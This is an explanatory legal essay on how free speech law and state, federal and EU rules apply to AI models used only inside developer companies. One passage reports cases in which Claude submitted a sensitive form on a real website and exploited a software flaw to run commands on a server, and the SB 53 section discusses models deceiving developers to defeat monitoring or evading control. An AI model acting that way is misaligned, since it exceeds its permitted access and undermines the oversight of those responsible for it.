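# Free speech rights and the regulation of AI models used only inside companies

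## Internal deployment and the free speech tests

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Lawyers have argued for several years about how it applies to artificial intelligence, mostly to chatbots that anyone can use. AI companies also run models that nobody outside the company can use, and these are often their strongest. California and New York have passed laws that cover these internal models, and a company may argue that such a law violates its freedom of speech. Courts follow a fairly settled series of steps to test that kind of claim, but they developed the steps for speakers and audiences that are easier to identify.

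### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model or system only within the organisation that developed it. In external deployment, the organisation makes the model available to customers or the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also separates internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building a tool and it does no useful work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had used nearly the same definition of internal deployment, adapted from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review which acknowledged that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

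A company can use a model only internally at first and later share it with outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

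Other models may never be released. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plans to release a model its staff already used heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps). By November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future top models for internal deployment only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources.

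Kwon and Casper compare the two kinds of deployment on several points, of which four matter most here:

| | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards; sometimes "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request |
| Access | Metered and logged use through a fixed interface | Staff can change the model's standing instructions and its connections to other tools; models can call on other models |
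| Uses | Customer services, with little access to sensitive data | AI research, analysis of user behaviour, strategy based on company secrets |
| Outside visibility | User reports, independent research, press coverage, scrutiny by rivals | Little beyond what the company itself reports |

The most discussed internal use is building the next model. Unlike a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers, an internal research system may be able to read the company's code, edit experimental code and launch training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) classes such work as "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure. These tasks also include writing text for another model to train on. On safeguards, Delaney and colleagues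 point to a trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how much the model helped with virology protocols.

These uses look different for free speech purposes. An engineer who asks a model why a program crashes and reads the explanation is receiving information, while a model that launches a training run unattended is closer to one machine operating another.

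A model used only inside a company can still affect systems outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's main model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Still, a regulator worried about such incidents could address what a model does to other people's computers without taking a position on what it communicates.

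Suppose a state forbids AI companies to let an internal model start a training run until a human employee has approved it. This would not deprive customers of a service or the public of anything to read. The model has no rights to assert, but the company might argue that the law interferes with its research or with how it designs a model, and an employee might object to losing information that the run would have produced. A court would have to decide whether either of them has a free speech claim before it asked whether the law was justified.

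### The order of the analysis

The First Amendment binds only the government, including states and cities as well as Congress. It does not apply if Anthropic keeps a model to itself or OpenAI forbids an engineer to describe one, because those are private companies' choices. Government action includes statutes, agency orders and court injunctions, and can include official retaliation. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic won a preliminary ruling against the federal government, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" to national security. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic argued that officials were punishing it for criticising the Pentagon's contracting position in the press. That is a very ordinary kind of free speech claim for a company, since the speech at issue was its own public criticism.

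The next question after government action is coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all. Courts ordinarily treat rules on price fixing and contracts as economic regulation, even though people use words to do both. People can also express an idea without words, for instance by burning a flag. But in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card, the Supreme Court rejected the view that "an apparently limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever someone means to express an idea by it (excerpted in WashU's *United States v. O'Brien*).

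Most of the uncertainty about internal models is over whether the First Amendment covers them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, are speech. At a September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do in creating AI systems is expressive, that a lot of it is not, and that the difficulty will be working out which is which.

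Even if an activity is covered, someone must hold the right. Salib (2024) observes that many scholars find AI output so similar to speech that they assume it must be someone's, and ask only whose. There are two main kinds of claim to the right. A speaker's claim is that a rule restricts what a person or company is saying. A listener's claim is that a rule keeps people from receiving information, whoever or whatever produced it.

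At the September panel, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued first from the rights of listeners. Americans have a right to read Aristotle, he said, even though Aristotle is dead and has no First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court relied on the rights of recipients in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Barthold also argued from the rights of speakers, saying that AI firms make expressive choices when they select training data or decide how firmly a chatbot should disagree with its user.

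Both arguments fit a public chatbot better than an internal model. An internal model's audience is almost entirely the developer's own staff, and a company that adjusts how a coding agent behaves is not obviously expressing a message to anyone. Barthold found the chatbot case fairly straightforward but acknowledged that agents complicate matters. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked how the First Amendment applies, if at all, when an AI system makes a mistake buying a user's airline ticket. Much internal use is agentic, so these two lawyers' doubts about agents matter most here.

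A free speech claim does not fail because the speaker is a company. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred banks and business corporations from spending money to influence most referendums. It reasoned that the value of speech to the public does not depend on whether the source is a corporation or an individual. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court extended this reasoning to candidate elections and struck down a federal ban on corporations spending their own funds on independent advertising for or against candidates. An AI developer can therefore bring a free speech claim in its own name. But both cases concerned messages to voters, which were plainly speech regardless of who paid for them, so they do not settle whether a company is speaking when it runs a model in its own data centre.

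A court then looks at what the rule targets. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message, and a viewpoint-based rule favours one opinion over another. Other rules regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to expression and burden speech only incidentally, as when a fire code stops a play by closing an unsafe theatre.

The line between speech and conduct can be hard to draw, as the Supreme Court's decision of 31 March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar* illustrates. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning treatment that aims to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, used no medication or physical methods. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices agreed, by eight votes to one, that the ban discriminated against Chiles for the views expressed in talk therapy. According to the official summary of the opinion,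 the law did not merely regulate conduct with an incidental effect on speech, because "All she does is speak". AI companies can cite the case to argue that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a professional service. The case helps them less when a model edits files and launches training runs, because the model is then doing a good deal besides producing words.

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules or orders that forbid speech before it happens, including requirements to get official permission. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A licence requirement is a prior restraint only if the licence is for speech, so requiring a driving licence is not one. A duty to get approval before using a model internally would therefore be a prior restraint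 only if free speech protection covers that use.

### The levels of scrutiny

The last step is to choose a level of scrutiny, which determines how much the government must prove in order to keep its rule.

Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It applies by default to content-based rules, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that laws rarely survive it. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service, a distinction based on content. The town said its sign code kept the streets attractive and the traffic safe, but a temporary sign for a church is no less attractive or more distracting than one for a candidate, and the Supreme Court struck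 the code down.

Intermediate scrutiny takes two main forms. The one from *O'Brien* covers conduct that mixes speech with something else. David O'Brien burned a draft card on the steps of a South Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, as FIRE's *United States v. O'Brien* relates, and a federal statute made it a crime to destroy the card. The Supreme Court held that such a law is valid if it meets these conditions:

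- the government has constitutional power to pass it;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- it restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

The government had practical reasons for wanting young men to keep their draft cards, since it used the cards to run the draft. The Court upheld the conviction.

The other form of intermediate scrutiny comes from *Central Hudson* (1980) and applies to commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction. The government must have a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. In *Central Hudson*, New York had banned electric utilities from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served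 it, but held that the ban went too far because it also covered advertisements for devices that would save energy.

*Zauderer* review is more lenient, and applies when the government requires, rather than forbids, a business to say something. In the original 1985 case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add this. The required disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably relate to the government's interest, and not be unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold cite a later case in which a federal appeals court upheld a city ordinance that made shops warn customers that carrying phones in their pockets might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines. Judges disagree about how far this test reaches beyond misleading advertisements,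 and about how much scientific dispute makes a fact "controversial".

Courts apply rational-basis review when a law raises no First Amendment problem and affects no other specially protected right. The law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the law might well be needless and wasteful in many cases, but it was enough that the legislature could have had a reason for it.

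*Chiles* illustrates how much the choice of test can matter, because different courts applied different tests to the same statute. The district court and the federal appeals court upheld Colorado's ban under what *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment* identifies as rational-basis review. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that they saw the ban as regulating professional conduct and affecting speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court sent the case back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

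If running a model inside a company is conduct, a legislature can require approvals or set limits for any rational reason, including a fear that later proves exaggerated. If it is speech, courts would probably strike down most rules based on its content.

Reporting rules complicate this because they can raise a separate speech question. Sokhansanj and Arnold state the principle that a law making a company publish facts about what it sells regulates that company's speech. The words in a mandatory public report are the company's, even if the model described in the report has never produced anything a court would call speech.

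### The absence of a ruling on internal models

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a law on a purely internal model restricts speech. The decisions on AI and free speech concern products on the market, and they also leave much unresolved. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes a chatbot case in which the judge, at an early stage, was cautious about extending First Amendment protection to the chatbot's output. The parties then agreed to settle, leaving the question undecided.

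The closest decision on reporting concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of the data used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed. The main dispute is over which level of First Amendment scrutiny applies. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (2026) warns that if the strictest reading of the First Amendment prevailed and the law were struck down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk.

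Bernal treated the required summaries as commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson* because, according to the part of the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they help people choose among the models on offer. People outside a company cannot choose a model that it uses only internally. A state that required a company to publish similar facts about an internal model would therefore need a different argument for treating the report as commercial speech. Without one, the law might face strict scrutiny, which Bernal took as the starting point for laws that compel public disclosure. Keeping a model internal may weaken the claim that running it is speech, but it may also make a duty to publish facts about it harder to defend.

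## Laws that reach models used only inside a company

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models that applies in part to internal models. Under all three laws, companies give most of the required information about internal use to a state agency in confidence. Only some of the duties therefore compel publication, which is difficult to defend against a free speech challenge. A company might still object to confidential reporting, on grounds that courts have not yet considered for AI. Congress has passed no comparable law. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's main AI statute covers internal deployment.

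The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), finds that all three share a core template, which comes from California's law.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since the start of 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither test depends on release, so a company can meet both as soon as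 it starts a large enough training run, even if it never intends to sell access to the model.

Release does matter for the transparency report, a public document that covers such things as a model's intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A developer owes this report only when it "deploys" a model, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party, so it owes none for a model it never releases. Giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Anthropic therefore owed no transparency report for Mythos Preview while only its staff had the model. It probably owed one once its cybersecurity partners had access, unless their main purpose was to evaluate the model.

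The other duties do reach internal models. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

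The company must then comply with its own framework. Suppose it promises there that no model will launch a training run without a human employee's approval. If the company broke that promise, the state Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state would be enforcing a limit on internal use that the company had chosen. The company could drop the promise if it published the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

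Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

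- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model could do the second or third without anyone outside the company using it. The developer sends only a summary, though, and does not have to include the test results behind it.

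These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The statute lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but it does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may forward. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. In its findings, the Legislature explained that such reports could contain information that threatens public safety.

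Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Most kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the weights. But no harm is required if a model deceives its developer in order to defeat the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An internal research agent could do this before any customer has used it.

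SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority as well as to managers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. For an internal model, these employees may be the only source of information that the company does not control.

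California still has much to decide about how it will implement the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and then, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds, its definition of "deploy" and its rules on what a framework must contain are nearly the same as California's. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it would not cover an internal model that a company built and ran entirely elsewhere.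 Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

Large developers must send their internal-use summaries to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, again every three months by default. A company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it can set one itself. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state Attorney General where appropriate. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

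The Act appears intended to exempt the reports from New York's freedom of information law. The exemption covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a mistake made in adapting California's text, where one section contains both the framework and the summaries. A separate exemption protects any report that the office passes on to another government body.

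Under the RAISE Act, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

New York, unlike California, also bars large developers from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. Since a company can develop and operate a model without releasing it, this duty covers purely internal models. The statement identifies the company and its offices, major owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years or when the information materially changes. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day.

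The required advance filing works more like a business registration than a licence. The Act gives the office no standard for refusing a properly completed statement, and the statement does not have to describe any model. The office could ask for more later, because the Act authorises it to write rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A rule requiring companies to publish facts about internal models would bring back the constitutional problem that confidential filing mostly avoids.

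### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date and 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties. The disclosure statement, which resembles New York's but must be renewed every year, is due from the beginning of 2027. The clause on internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies from 2027 as well. If so, companies will have to send Illinois summaries of their internal risk assessments a year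 before the state requires a framework explaining how they do those assessments. Companies that already follow California's law will have such a framework anyway.

The summaries go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. As in California, only officials with a specific need to know may see them, and the state's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. Illinois also adopted California's protections for employees who report dangers, and New York's scale of penalties.

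The auditor may see more than the state does. A developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Some information about how a developer manages its internal models could therefore reach the public in an auditor's words.

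The NYU Stern Center calls this a relatively modest audit because it checks whether a company follows its own published framework and does not evaluate what a model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years". A model that stays internal is never "deployed" as the Act defines the word, so it is unclear how long a company whose only frontier models were internal would have to keep the report.

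### Proposals in Congress

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Kwon and Casper find a mismatch between two of its definitions. A covered developer is anyone developing advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a company that builds a model to automate its own research. If covered, that company would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill's ban on deploying a system without complying would not cover use inside the company, because "deploy" means to release a system or provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

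So a company could have a duty to cooperate over an internal model but escape the deployment ban if it refused. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems that never leave the developer's custody. The request power would still be far more intrusive than anything in the state laws, because the department could ask for the model itself, while the state agencies receive summaries.

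In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft of a broader federal framework. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That bar could matter more for internal models than the disclosure duty would. The state laws apply to a company because it trains a model, and much of what they require about internal use concerns development. Courts would probably have to decide whether requiring a summary of risks from internal use "targets" development.

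By early December 2026 neither proposal had become law. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Senator Maria Cantwell has put forward another framework. Discussing it for the Cato Institute, Londono argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any federal statute should replace the patchwork of state laws. After the November elections, Londono saw support for heavier regulation among the incoming members, but noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Meanwhile, the executive branch has acted without Congress through Executive Order 14409 and an export directive of June 2026.

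### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use" in the Union. On an ordinary reading, a company that gives its engineers in Paris an internal coding agent has put that agent into service.

Article 2(8) supports the opposite conclusion, because it excludes research, testing and development activity on an AI system or model before the system or model goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that everything it does with an unreleased model is research of this kind. Kwon and Casper answer that the exclusion covers only what comes before deployment, whether internal or external, and so ends when the company starts using the system for its own work. On this reading, the two articles describe successive stages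 of a system's life. The reading is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a model that engineers keep retraining while they use it, because there may be no day on which development stops and use begins.

Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exclusion covers a model built to study AI safety, but not one that speeds up the development of a commercial product. A company whose internal model did only AI research would have the best chance of disputing their reading.

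These articles concern AI systems, but the Act's rules on catastrophic dangers apply mainly to general-purpose *models*. For models, Article 2(1)(a) covers "placing on the market" and does not mention own use. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should also count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that the provider puts into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this would cover most internal models, since a company usually has to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before the model can work.

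Under the same recital, however, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, provided that people's rights are not affected. A model that drafts a company's holiday rota would surely qualify, but one that writes the training code for the company's next chatbot is much easier to describe as essential to a product. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, so both points are open to argument.

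Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, tests the arguments on each side and calls the matter "an open question". Pistillo also examines ways the Act could apply that do not depend on the provider's conduct alone. The Act covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and providers elsewhere if their systems' output is used in the Union. Either provision might apply to an American company with European staff, even if it ran the model only on servers in the United States. Pistillo suggests that the coverage provisions and the exclusions complement each other when each is given its most plausible meaning.

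If the Act does apply, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies sign it voluntarily to show compliance. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and to report serious incidents. They set their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. The detailed Model Report, which describes a model's capabilities and test results, is due only when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a purely internal model, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's powers to enforce them.

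A developer that objected to these duties could invoke two rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and impart information, and Article 13 requires that the arts and scientific research be free of constraint. Article 52 lets the EU limit both rights by law if it respects their essence and the limit is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and does not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. This test is unlike the First Amendment's levels of scrutiny, and a court applying it would focus less than an American court on whether running a model is speech, and more on how much the rule interferes with research and what danger it prevents. A confidential risk report would probably be easy to justify. A ban on using models in AI research would interfere directly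 with what Article 13 protects, and the EU would need good evidence that a milder rule, such as human review of training runs, would not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have weighed either right in a case about an internal model.

### Three gaps, and what has changed since January 2026

Kwon and Casper compared these laws as they stood in January 2026, before New York finished its amendment and Illinois acted. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

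The first is unclear scope. California and New York refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a company cannot tell from the text whether it means many users, long hours or heavy reliance on the output. Illinois has since copied the word without defining it. New York's office could clarify it by rule. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update several definitions, but "extensively" is not among them. The gap is limited because "extensively" governs what the published framework must say about the decision to use a model, while the duty to send summaries covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive.

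Another gap comes from fixed reporting dates. Outside customers want a product that stays the same for a while, but a company's own engineers may not. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be able to do much more, yet if the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, the company need not disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. The European code requires faster updates in principle, since a signatory must update its Model Report when a model gains tools or computing power that materially change its capabilities, but the company decides what is material. The Illinois audit will help only a little, because an auditor who comes once a year to check whether a company followed its own criteria for updates may discover a violation long after it happened.

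The remaining gap is that regulators depend on companies to tell them which models exist. An agency needs to know about a model to decide whether the law applies, but it can't demand that information until the law applies. This part of the analysis is the most out of date. From January 2027 large developers will have to identify themselves in Illinois as well as New York. Kwon and Casper also found no independent check on what companies told the states, and Illinois will have one from 2028. Still, neither state's disclosure statement has to list a company's models, and the auditor will test compliance rather than capability. An agency may know that a company is covered, and have an auditor's confirmation that it follows its procedures, without knowing what its strongest model can do.

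### Reporting, approval and limits on use

No law in the three states, whether in force or yet to take effect, requires a company to get an official's permission before using a model internally. The table sorts the duties as they apply to a model that stays inside the company.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Reporting | Approval | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | Public framework; confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services; incidents within 15 days | None | None set by the state; the company must follow its own framework |
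| New York RAISE Act: takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but to the Department of Financial Services; incidents within 72 hours | None, but a filed disclosure statement and payment are required to develop or operate a model | As in California |
| Illinois Act: takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 | Confidential summaries to the emergency management agency; incidents within 72 hours; public framework and redacted audit report | None, but a filed disclosure statement and fee are required to develop or operate a model | As in California, from 2028 |
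| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: not enacted | Code, training data and weights on request | None for internal use; the deployment ban applies only outside the developer's custody | None for internal use |
| House draft of June 2026: not enacted | Disclosure of catastrophic risks by large developers | None reported | Steps to address catastrophic risks; a three-year bar on some state laws |
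| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: in force, coverage of internal use disputed | Safety framework and serious incidents; Model Report only on market placement | None for internal use of a general-purpose model | Signatories apply their own criteria for acceptable risk |

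## Whether unreleased weights, and running them, are speech

To run a model, a company loads its weights, a file of billions of numbers, onto chips that use them to compute a response to input from a user or another program. The closest court decisions concern ordinary software. They suggest that a company has a weak speech claim when it merely stores or runs a model, and a stronger one when people use code or weights to explain something to each other.

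### The software cases

In the 1990s the federal government restricted the export of encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused him permission to share either the program or an academic paper describing it.

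Bernstein sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority considered source code, the form of a program that people write and read, expressive because cryptographers used it to state their ideas exactly and to review each other's work. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer can run, because they had no evidence about whether anyone used it to express ideas.

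*Bernstein* is often cited for the slogan "code is speech", but no court has to follow the decision, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened. Rozenshtein also thinks people read too much into the decision. It established only that code can be speech, which leaves open whether any particular piece of code is.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They said a court should consider what the code could do only when applying intermediate scrutiny, and they sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules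 passed that test.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has paid more attention to who or what receives the code. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures, contracts to trade a currency later at a price agreed now. The sellers told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgement. The regulator said the sellers had to register as trading advisers. The court held that the signals, when sold for use in this way, were not protected speech, because the sellers expected the humans who read them to react as automatically as a machine.

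A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Eric Corley had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, and federal copyright law banned distributing such tools. The court held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech. What a program communicates to its user may be speech, depending partly on whether it engages the user's mind. Code that one programmer sends to another, even object code, is speech if it conveys information a human can understand. Corley still lost, because the law applied to his program based on its ability to decrypt DVDs and survived intermediate scrutiny.

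The newest appellate decision, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), involved computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who had no gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed, which publishes the files, argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. The court disagreed. It held that judges must look at how people use the particular code that a law restricts, and must consider:

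- whether it is source code, object code or something else;
- how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether the code performs a function, expresses an idea or does both;
- what, if anything, the code communicates.

The court also rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music. It reasoned that playing from a score is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. The fact that someone could learn from the code is not enough for First Amendment protection either. The court borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank.

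Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or what ideas they conveyed, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. An AI developer challenging a rule on weights would likewise need to describe how people use those weights to communicate. Still, Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, since the court accepted that some code can be speech.

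The ruling may not last. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and says that the appeals courts disagree. The justices requested a response from New Jersey in September and the state filed it on 25 November, but the docket lists no decision on whether to hear the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

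For now, the answer depends partly on where a company sues. A challenge to New York's RAISE Act would probably go to judges who must follow *Vartuli* and *Corley*, while one to California's SB 53 would probably go to courts in the Ninth Circuit, where *Bernstein* is no longer binding.

### The dispute over weights

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues for treating weights as speech, an argument that depends on separating the weights from the algorithms that use them. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have generally let the government restrict instructions, including those for evading tax or making illegal drugs, under intermediate scrutiny. Weights are data, and in a large language model they represent patterns in an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote.

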